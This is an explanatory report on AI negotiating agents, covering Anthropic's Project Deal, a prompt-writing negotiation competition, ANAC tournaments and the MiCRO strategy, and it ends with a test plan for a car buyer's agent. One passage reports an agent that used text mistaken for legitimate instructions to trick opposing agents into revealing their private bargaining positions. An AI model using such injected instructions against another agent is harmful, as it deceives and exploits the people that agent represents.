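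Tough instructions may still help. The buyers' result is compatible with anything from paying about 3.30 dollars less to paying 4.50 more, so the experiment could easily have missed a saving as large as the one from switching to Opus. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but people chose their own instructions, so the aggressive bargainers may have been trading different kinds of goods.

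Adjusting for asking prices may also hide a real effect of the instructions, because the user tells the agent what price to ask. If some of the 6 dollars came from opening higher, then asking for more helped, even though a more aggressive tone did not. But the aggressive sellers may instead have owned more valuable things.

### One model, 197 sets of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. It drew 278 entrants, 197 of whom reached the final, and the agents completed 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, every agent met every other agent in both roles in three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

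All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers told to ignore anything it had learned about negotiation and follow only the entrant's advice. Differences in results therefore came almost entirely from the prompts. The researchers judged each agent on how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, what impression it left on the other side and how few messages it needed.

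The prompts made a large difference. In the chair negotiation, the weakest agent gained an average of $9.80 over its alternative, and the strongest gained $49.13. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal ranged from 40% to 86%. Each agent's average covers 392 negotiations, too many for luck to explain most of the spread.

To see what the good prompts had in common, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each one from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers separately rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with its scores. The table shows how results changed with a 50-point increase in either score. Figures in parentheses aren't statistically significant.

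| Result | 50 more points of warmth | 50 more points of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, dollars gained, failures included | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Chair, dollars gained per deal | (−1.00) | +4.00 |
| Rental, points, failures included | +226 | (−17) |
| Rental, points per deal | −90 | (+10) |
| Employment, points, failures included | +112 | (+26) |
| Employment, points per deal | −33 | +28 |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, even though their deals in the two contract negotiations had slightly worse terms. About a third of the negotiations in the final failed. In the rental scenario, an agent got 500 points if the negotiation failed and about 2,700 for the average deal, so it could concede a lot to avoid failing and still come out ahead.

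Entrants seem to have expected the opposite. After seeing their results from the preliminary round, they made their prompts for the final less warm and more dominant on average. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. A more successful agent, Therapist 2.0, built rapport first, then used what it had learned to get as much as it could from the deal.

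An agent can gain by making aggressive proposals when a rejection does it little harm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents in trading games. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected.

Warmth and dominance together explain only a small part of why some prompts did better. The published regression results imply that they account for about a tenth of the variation between agents in the chair negotiation and just under a quarter in the rental one.

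Preparation may explain some of the rest. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a similar agent that earned the most points in the rental and employment scenarios. It also considered what the other side might want, compared several strategies and kept this reasoning out of its messages. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value, and its opponents gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent. One prompt among 197 doesn't prove that preparation caused the success, but a car buyer's agent needs most of these steps anyway.

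Another agent did very well at claiming value because it manipulated its opponents into revealing their private bargaining positions, using text that they mistook for legitimate instructions. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents, which lowered its overall rank. If a firm's agent did the same thing to a consumer's agent, a low rating would do little to help the consumer, because the firm would still have the money.

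### Why the two studies disagree

The findings from Project Deal and the competition conflict less than they appear to. Project Deal tested only one feature of the instructions, whether they called for aggression, and the closest equivalent in the competition, dominance, also had a modest effect. The large differences in the competition were between whole prompts, which entrants had tested and revised for days. Project Deal's instructions came from a short interview, and Anthropic didn't test whether a more detailed strategy would have helped.

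The competition was also much better at detecting small effects because its agents bargained over the same chair thousands of times, while Project Deal's participants traded everything from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, usually once per market. Those participants were also trading with coworkers they would see again, whereas some contest entrants built agents to exploit the others.

The choice of model also matters. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini failed to reach possible deals far more often than any other model. If warmth helps mainly by preventing failed negotiations, it may help much less with models that rarely fail, and the slightly worse terms that come with it might matter more. Instructions to prepare may also add less to newer models that already reason before they answer.

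In a third experiment, described in *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy or sell a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for 18,000 dollars and the buyer could get one from a dealer for 22,000. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on how much their agents gained.

The results were nearly the reverse of Project Deal's. The text of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes, and their writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) adds that outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and that gender and personality helped predict an agent's results even though the agent knew neither. People differed in what the paper calls "machine fluency," the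 ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals. Researchers can also assign traits to agents directly. In *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (2025), agreeableness and extraversion affected simulated price bargaining.

Better models might appear not to matter in a comparison that upgrades both agents at once. In Project Deal, Opus raised the price by 2.68 dollars as a seller and lowered it by 2.45 dollars as a buyer. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel out and the average price would rise by only about 0.23 dollars, even if a buyer who upgraded alone would save money.

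None of these studies shows whether a user should spend more on the model or on the instructions. Anthropic randomised the model but not the instructions, and Vaccaro and colleagues varied the instructions but used only one model. An answer would require an experiment that randomly combined several models with several complete sets of instructions.

### A consumer facing a firm

Anthropic acknowledges that its market wasn't especially competitive. Its participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and none sold the same product every day. A car dealer could test its agent's instructions on thousands of customers, while a buyer might write a prompt once. The dealer can also choose its own model, so a buyer may need a strong model just to avoid being at a disadvantage.

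Warmth may matter less as well. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. A buyer who badly needs a car may therefore put up with a dealer's rude agent, but the dealer has other customers and can end the negotiation. If ordinary code sets the dealer's prices, the buyer's tone won't change them.

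The competition also rewarded agents for pleasing their opponents, which a one-time car buyer has little reason to pay for. Language models produced the opponents' ratings. In a separate check on 228 cases, such ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human negotiators' ratings, so they are only a rough guide to how people would feel.

For the car buyer, a sensible approach is to use a strong model and give it specific instructions: open near 8,000 dollars, treat 9,600 as the limit without a warranty, and value the warranty at 1,000. An instruction like "Be aggressive" leaves the agent to guess all three numbers. Politeness does no harm as long as it doesn't lead the agent to make larger concessions.

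### Detecting a poor bargainer that feels fair

LaMontagne points out that users can't tell whether an agent got the best offer, and that the company supplying the agent has no incentive to show them. Satisfaction surveys may miss deals that fall short, so an auditor needs something to compare the deal with.

The auditor could replay the purchase with another agent. Because the dealer's later replies depended on the first agent's offers, this would require a simulated dealer that can respond to new ones. Against the steady dealer, such a test would show the conceder paying 473 dollars more than the Boulware agent. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source simulation of markets with customers' and businesses' agents, could be a starting point. The result would depend on how closely the simulated dealer resembled the real one, so the auditor should try several kinds of dealer.

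Language models can bargain differently each time, so a single replay is weak evidence. If prices typically vary by 150 dollars from run to run, the auditor would need about 35 replays with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 100 dollars.

An auditor can still find warning signs in the transcript. The conceder, for example, raises its offer by 1,010 dollars in its first step, after the dealer has cut its price by only 120. The auditor could also stop the transcript at each of the dealer's offers and ask other good agents what they would do. If several would have refused the price that the first agent accepted, the first agent probably settled too early.

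The other option is to compare the price with what other people paid. This is difficult with used cars because they differ in mileage and condition, and each one is usually sold only once at a time. Project Deal avoided the problem by selling the same items in parallel markets. Even then, it took 782 deals to estimate the buyer's saving to within about 2 dollars, so one person could learn very little from their own purchases.

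A company with many users could compare two agents by randomly assigning users to each and measuring what they end up paying. It should include users whose negotiations failed and who bought elsewhere. Otherwise, an agent that closes only the easiest deals would look better than it is. An outside auditor should also include agents from other companies, because if most buyers use the same weak agent, its deals will look normal compared with the average price.

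Price comparisons can't detect every bad purchase. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Auditors should also ask users whether they wanted what the agent bought.

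## Testing an agent in tournaments

Both sides in a tournament are programs, so the organiser, unlike an auditor of real purchases, knows both sides' limits and can repeat the same negotiation with a different buyer's agent.

### How ANAC runs a competition

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 competition. Each of the 18 teams entered an agent and a scenario, which consists of a set of possible deals (the domain) and a utility function for each side. Every agent met every other agent in every scenario, once on each side. A full round took 5,508 negotiations, and the organisers ran it three times. The eight agents with the highest average utility went on to the final.

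An agent had access to the possible deals and its own utility function, but not to its opponent's preferences. The two agents shared a three-minute time limit, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Some scenarios also had a discount factor, which made late deals worth less. Agents couldn't store anything between negotiations, so, like a one-time car buyer, they couldn't draw on past dealings with an opponent.

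Because the entrants wrote the scenarios, the organisers couldn't favour a particular approach. But most teams submitted fairly small scenarios in which both sides could do well. In one, a car buyer and a dealer negotiated over six features, such as air conditioning and extra speakers. Both could get nearly everything they wanted, which isn't possible when the two sides haggle over price alone. The finalists' average scores in this scenario ranged from 0.786 to 0.958.

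The organisers ran the competition on GENIUS, a platform that simulates single negotiations or whole tournaments and includes a library of scenarios and past agents. The 2024 and 2025 competitions used NegMAS, a newer platform that can also run many agents built for GENIUS.

### What the scores measure

Suppose the buyer's agent gets the car for 8,920 dollars. To score both sides, let the dealer's utility rise from 0 at 8,000 dollars to 1 at 10,000, so its floor of 8,800 is worth 0.4. The Nash solution, a price of 9,200 dollars, is worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.6 to the dealer.

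| Score | How to calculate it | Result at 8,920 |
|---|---|---|
| Own utility | The buyer's utility from the deal | 0.54 |
| Advantage | Own utility minus the reservation value | 0.34 |
| Social welfare | The sum of both sides' utilities | 1 |
| Distance from the Nash solution | The straight-line distance between the deal and the Nash solution on a graph of the two utilities | 0.20 |

Social welfare is 1 for every deal in a negotiation over price alone, so it can't be used to compare deals. The distance from the Nash solution counts against the buyer's agent here, because it would be zero if the buyer paid 280 dollars more, or 9,200 dollars. Both scores are useful for checking whether agents waste value when there are several terms to trade. The most important score for a consumer is the average advantage, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

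How a tournament scores failed negotiations can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose a tough agent and a flexible agent each negotiate ten times in a test. The tough agent agrees on 8,900 dollars in six negotiations and fails to reach a deal in four. The flexible agent agrees on 9,100 dollars in all ten.

| Value given to a failed negotiation | Tough agent's average utility | Flexible agent's average utility |
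|---|---|---|
| Failures left out | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 (other car at 9,600) | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 (other car at 9,200) | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The tough agent looks better when the average covers only completed deals, but worse when it also includes failures. If the other car costs less than 9,400 dollars, the tough agent is better even with failures included, assuming neither agent changes how it bargains. As with the acceptance conditions, scoring every failure as zero understates a tough agent's value to a buyer with a good alternative.

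Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, found such a reversal between two past ANAC winners. In negotiations that ended in a deal, PonPoko averaged 0.881 and AgreeableAgent2018 averaged 0.817. But PonPoko reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations and AgreeableAgent2018 in 98%, so AgreeableAgent2018 had the higher overall average, 0.805 against 0.796.

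### What won the early competitions

The first competition, in 2010, had seven entrants. The winner, Agent K, used the average and spread of its opponent's offers to estimate the best offer that the opponent would ever make. It then lowered its own demands towards that estimate:

target utility = 1 − (1 − estimate) × t^α

With an estimate of 0.6 and α at 3, Agent K would still demand 0.95 halfway through. It offered random deals above its target.

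Its developers entered the same agent in 2011 under the name AgentK2, and it came fourth, in a statistical tie with three others. The table gives average utilities for five of the eight finalists, with their ranks in brackets. The figures for the final come from 30 repetitions that the organisers ran afterwards.

| Agent | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.708 (2) | 0.749 (1) |
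| Gahboninho | 0.756 (1) | 0.740 (2) |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 (5) | 0.686 (3) |
| AgentK2 | 0.702 (4) | 0.681 (4) |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 (3) | 0.617 (8) |

HardHeaded conceded along a preset curve and used its frequency model to choose among deals that were about equally good for it. Gahboninho first tested whether its opponent was adapting to it. If so, it conceded almost nothing and waited for the opponent to give in. Otherwise, it became more flexible.

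HardHeaded had the best score in only three of the eight scenarios. The two leaders gained most of their advantage over third place in the two scenarios where the sides' interests conflicted most. In each of the other six, even the worst finalist got at least 80% of the highest score. ValueModelAgent never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7, and it averaged 0.037 in the largest scenario, which was one of the two with strong conflict.

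Baarslag and colleagues also tested the finalists against two simple opponents, one that conceded steadily and one that never conceded. They measured how far each agent lowered its demands on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (offering the opponent's best possible deal). Against the opponent that conceded steadily, HardHeaded conceded 0.04, less than any other finalist. Among the finalists and five standard strategies, those that conceded less to this opponent tended to score higher, and the amount conceded explained 86% of the variation in scores.

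Against the opponent that never moved, it explained only 20%. An agent could get a deal with that opponent only by giving in completely, as one finalist, TheNegotiator, always did. A dealer could exploit such an agent by repeating its list price, as long as that price was no higher than the buyer's walk-away price.

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) describes a tournament whose organisers changed the task almost every year. They introduced outside options in 2012, learning from earlier negotiations in 2013, very large domains in 2014 and negotiations among more than two parties in 2015, when 24 teams entered. The 2012 winner, CUHKAgent, used a method based on reinforcement learning to make its offers acceptable without letting opponents exploit it.

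In 2017, three agents had to agree on each deal, and the same agents met five times in each scenario so that they could learn from experience. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2021) report in *ANAC 2017* that the winner, PonPokoAgent, ignored its earlier negotiations. It picked one of five concession patterns at random each time, which made it hard for the others to learn its strategy. Under one pattern, it demanded at least 0.9 until the last 1% of the time, then dropped to about 0.7. It averaged 0.75. The runner-up, CaduceusDC16, put each decision to a vote among successful agents from previous years.

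A separate prize that year went to the agent with the highest average product of all three utilities. ParsCat2 won it with 0.509, although it hadn't qualified for the final on individual utility, and PonPokoAgent hadn't qualified for the final on the product.

### Running a factory

Agents in ANAC's supply-chain league compete to earn the most profit for the factories they manage.

In the league's simpler track, OneShot, an agent must buy or sell a certain quantity each day and pays a penalty for trading too much or too little. Unsold goods perish, so each day is almost a separate game. In the Standard track, factories can store goods for a fee and negotiate delivery dates, and some must buy and sell at the same time.

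The 2024 OneShot winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, searched every combination of the offers it had received for the one with the smallest penalty. If a factory needs 10 units and its suppliers offer 3, 4, 5 and 7, there are 16 combinations, including buying nothing, and only 3 and 7 add up to 10. The Standard winner, PenguinAgent, adapted a textbook method for keeping stocks low. Several rivals modelled their opponents, but according to Aydoğan and colleagues, both winners ignored opponents' behaviour and "tried to play the domain".

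The 2025 league had the same rules, and simple methods won again. CautiousOneShotAgent still had the highest OneShot score, 1.0915, while the three new agents that shared first place scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. In the Standard track, PenguinAgent lost only to AS0, which set its minimum prices from its expected production and storage costs. Aydoğan and colleagues note that from 2020 until 2025, every finalist had beaten the previous year's winner.

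A factory can lose a lot of money by trading the wrong quantity, and it can avoid that by examining the offers it already has. This explains much of the success of simple rules, but it doesn't apply to someone buying one car. For the car buyer, knowing the domain would mean knowing what such cars sell for and what repairs cost. An agent with good price data and a simple concession schedule might do better than one with a sophisticated opponent model and no data on the car's value, though the factory results don't test this.

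### MiCRO

The most serious challenge to ANAC's results came from an agent with almost no strategy. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, introduced MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, it ranks all possible deals from best to worst for its own user.
2. On each turn, it counts the distinct offers it has made and the distinct offers it has received.
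3. If it has made no more than it has received, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random. It also does this if the next deal is below its reservation value.
4. It accepts any offer at least as good as the lowest one it is currently willing to make, unless that offer is below its reservation value.

MiCRO does not learn, model its opponent or track time. It needs only a ranking of the possible offers, not a utility function. It also ignores the size of the opponent's concessions, because an offer that is only slightly better for the buyer may be much worse for the dealer. MiCRO therefore counts every new offer as a concession, even if it is worse for the buyer than the last one.

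Suppose MiCRO bargains for both a car buyer and a dealer, in steps of 100 dollars. The dealer's agent first asks for 10,000 dollars and the buyer's agent offers 8,000. They then move to 9,900 and 8,100, and continue conceding 100 dollars each per round. When the dealer's agent asks for 9,000, the buyer's agent accepts, because it was about to offer 9,000 itself. If the dealer's agent instead kept repeating 9,500, the buyer's agent would soon stop conceding too, and would repeat its earlier offers until the dealer's agent made a new one.

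De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top three or four agents from each of four ANAC competitions. The table shows the average utility of MiCRO and of its best rival, first with and then without negotiations between an agent and a copy of itself.

| Rivals from | Best rival | With own copy: MiCRO / rival | Without: MiCRO / rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AgentLG | 0.689 / 0.66 | 0.663 / 0.66 |
| 2013 | MetaAgent | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
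| 2018 | BetaOne | 0.667 / 0.654 | 0.641 / 0.636 |
| 2019 | AgentGG | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

MiCRO came first or shared first place every time. Its lead was larger when agents also negotiated against copies of themselves, because MiCRO does very well against itself. Without those matches, it roughly tied with the best rival in three of the four tests, which is still remarkable for such a simple agent. The 2018 and 2019 agents were also designed for different conditions, since the 2018 competition had three-party negotiations and the 2019 one gave agents only partial rankings. The 2012 and 2013 results don't have this problem.

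### Why such a simple agent does well

When two MiCRO agents meet, each moves down its own list at the same speed until they agree on a deal acceptable to both. De Jonge calls the lowest utility each agent is willing to accept at that point its balance value. Against a consistent opponent, MiCRO never agrees to a deal below its balance value.

A consistent agent doesn't refuse an offer and then propose something no better for itself, unless it has first tried proposing the refused offer. The car buyer's agent with a fixed threshold of 0.65 was inconsistent because it refused to pay 8,920 dollars and then offered 8,945.

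The balance values were close to the Nash solution in most ANAC domains. De Jonge compared the two in the 35 domains from 2012 and 2013, with reservation values set to zero. They were within 0.1 of each other for both sides in 29 domains, and within 0.05 in 20. They are identical if each side has the same number of deals that are at least as good for it as the Nash solution. This holds in the car example if we ignore the outside options, since the Nash solution is then 9,000 dollars and each side has 11 prices at least that good.

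Later theory strengthened the result. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, de Jonge proved in 2024 that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in ANAC's domains.

The symmetry is easy to break. Suppose the possible prices ran from 8,000 to 12,000 dollars, with the same hidden limits as before. Two MiCRO agents would now move toward 10,000. The buyer's agent would stop at its limit of 9,600 and start repeating its earlier offers, and the dealer's agent would stop at 10,300 in response. They would never reach a deal, although any price between 8,800 and 9,600 would suit both sides.

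MiCRO also needs enough turns. Against the steady dealer, with about ten turns and steps of 100 dollars, it offers 8,900 at *t* = 0.9 and the dealer accepts. With steps of 10 dollars, it would reach at most 8,100 by the deadline and lose the deal. This hardly matters in ANAC's three-minute negotiations, since two MiCRO agents agreed within 80 seconds even with 390,625 possible deals.

De Jonge concludes that success in these domains doesn't show that a complicated agent's extra parts are helping. Developers should use harder domains or at least compare their agents with MiCRO. De Jonge doesn't recommend MiCRO for practical use or conclude that opponent models are useless. The earlier comparison of opponent models found only small gains, but it used similar scenarios, so the models might help more in less regular ones.

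### MiCRO with three parties

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations in which three agents must all agree, as a buyer, a dealer and a lender might. Their version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many distinct offers as it has. If it matched the average or the most active opponent instead, one agent could make no new offers while the other two conceded to it.

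This rule could produce a deadlock. One agent might keep accepting another's old offer while the third kept refusing it, so nobody made a new one. The researchers solved this by also counting acceptances, since an agent that accepts a new deal has conceded as much as one that proposes it.

They tested MiCRO against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018 in ten scenarios from the 2015 competition:

| Agent | Average utility | Average utility of a deal | Negotiations ending in a deal |
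|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. But the three winners all had more elaborate strategies than MiCRO, so even a tie would suggest that the three-party scenarios are also too easy.

### How much depends on who else enters

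HardHeaded won in 2011 only because of its meetings with Gahboninho. Against the other six finalists, Gahboninho averaged 0.767 and HardHeaded 0.756. When the two met, HardHeaded got 0.706 and Gahboninho 0.574. A consumer whose dealers all used software like the other six would have been slightly better off with Gahboninho.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis treats the choice of agent as a move in a game. Researchers measure how each agent does against every other agent and against a copy of itself. They then look for an empirical Nash equilibrium, a combination of agents in which no player would gain by being the only one to switch agents.

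When Baarslag and colleagues did this for single negotiations between the 2011 finalists, they found no equilibrium. The best reply to Gahboninho was Nice Tit-for-Tat, the best reply to Nice Tit-for-Tat was AgentK2, and the best reply to AgentK2 was Gahboninho. From every starting pair, a series of best switches led into this cycle, which did not include the winner, HardHeaded.

They also analysed tournaments with eight players who could each use any of the eight agents. The only equilibrium had seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat, and 37% of the possible starting combinations led to it. The rest led to a cycle in which the players using HardHeaded scored highest. HardHeaded does well when its opponents concede, but in the largest scenario two copies of it never reached a deal with each other.

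The same method explains how MiCRO could be a strong agent without winning. It came only ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition, but a later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among all the entrants. In 2023 it came second of 15. In the three-party experiment, three MiCROs formed an equilibrium, averaging 0.837 each, and so did three PonPokos, averaging 0.746 each. But MiCRO was the worst of the four agents to use against one MiCRO and one PonPoko.

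This kind of analysis identifies which agents would remain in use if everyone chose well, rather than which agent won. However, it covers only the agents in the experiment. It also assumes that people know how those agents perform and switch to better ones, but most consumers don't know which agent a dealer uses.

### What a tournament leaves out

In recent leagues, ANAC's organisers have responded to the regularity of the early domains by requiring agents to estimate hidden limits, coordinate several deals and mislead opponents. A developer can also make any set of scenarios less regular by giving one side many more acceptable deals than the other or by varying the outside options.

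The lack of real firms' agents is harder to fix. Competition agents are useful stand-ins because they are varied and ANAC publishes their code. But students and researchers built most of them to do well on average in unfamiliar scenarios. A dealer's agent would also have the advantages of repeated sales described earlier. It might send persuasive messages, or give up one sale so that other buyers' agents don't learn that it gives in.

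A tournament can therefore show that an agent is bad, for example that it gives in to any dealer that refuses to concede. But it can't predict how much a good agent will save against a particular firm. Estimating that requires the randomised comparison of real purchases described earlier.

### A test plan for the car buyer's agent

The main score should be the buyer's average saving compared with the outside option, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Developers should choose this score before running the test, or they may be tempted to pick whichever one makes their agent look best. They should also report the share of negotiations that end in a deal and any deals beyond the user's limit.

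| What to vary | Settings | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer's strategy | Steady, Boulware, imitator, never concedes, leaves at *t* = 0.8 | The agent suits only one kind of dealer |
| Number of turns | 10, 100 and 1,000 | It concedes too slowly when there are few turns |
| Price of the other car | 8,700, 9,200 and 9,600 | It accepts bad deals or ignores a better alternative |
| Who moves first | Buyer, dealer | Its plan depends on having the last turn |

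These settings make 90 combinations, so with 20 repetitions of each, every agent plays 1,800 negotiations. The dealer's floor should vary around 8,800 so that an agent can't do well by learning that number. When the other car costs less than the floor, the negotiation should end without a deal.

The agents should also swap sides, because one side of a scenario can be easier than the other. In a 2011 scenario about two people shopping for groceries, one was easier to satisfy and so likely to get better results. The buyers' scores should still have their own column, because a consumer's agent won't be selling, and the freight tournament showed that designs can differ much more as sellers than as buyers.

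The test should include a linear schedule, a Boulware schedule and MiCRO as simple baselines. If an agent with a language model and an opponent model can't beat them, its developers have no evidence that the extra parts are worth adding.

**Paired comparisons.** Two agents should face the same dealer with the same floor, deadline and outside option, so developers can compare their results case by case. Suppose the standard deviation of savings across settings is about 300 dollars, but that of the difference between two agents in the same setting is only 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 50 dollars, a paired test needs about 35 pairs. Without pairing, each agent would need about 565 negotiations.

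**Correction for multiple tests.** A developer who compares an agent with ten equally good rivals, at the usual 5% significance level, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference if the tests are independent. Holm's method keeps this chance to at most 5%. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on. Once one fails, that difference and all the remaining ones are treated as not significant. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first two differences are significant, because 0.03 is above 0.05 / 2.

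**Unseen opponents.** The 2011 finalists had two weeks to improve their agents using the full qualifying results, and the organisers changed the scenarios before the final so that nobody could benefit from tuning an agent to the old ones. Developers can likewise keep some dealers for testing. They might build the agent using the five strategies in the table, then test it once against past ANAC agents and a language-model dealer that it has not faced before. If they change the agent because of those results, they need new dealers for the next test.
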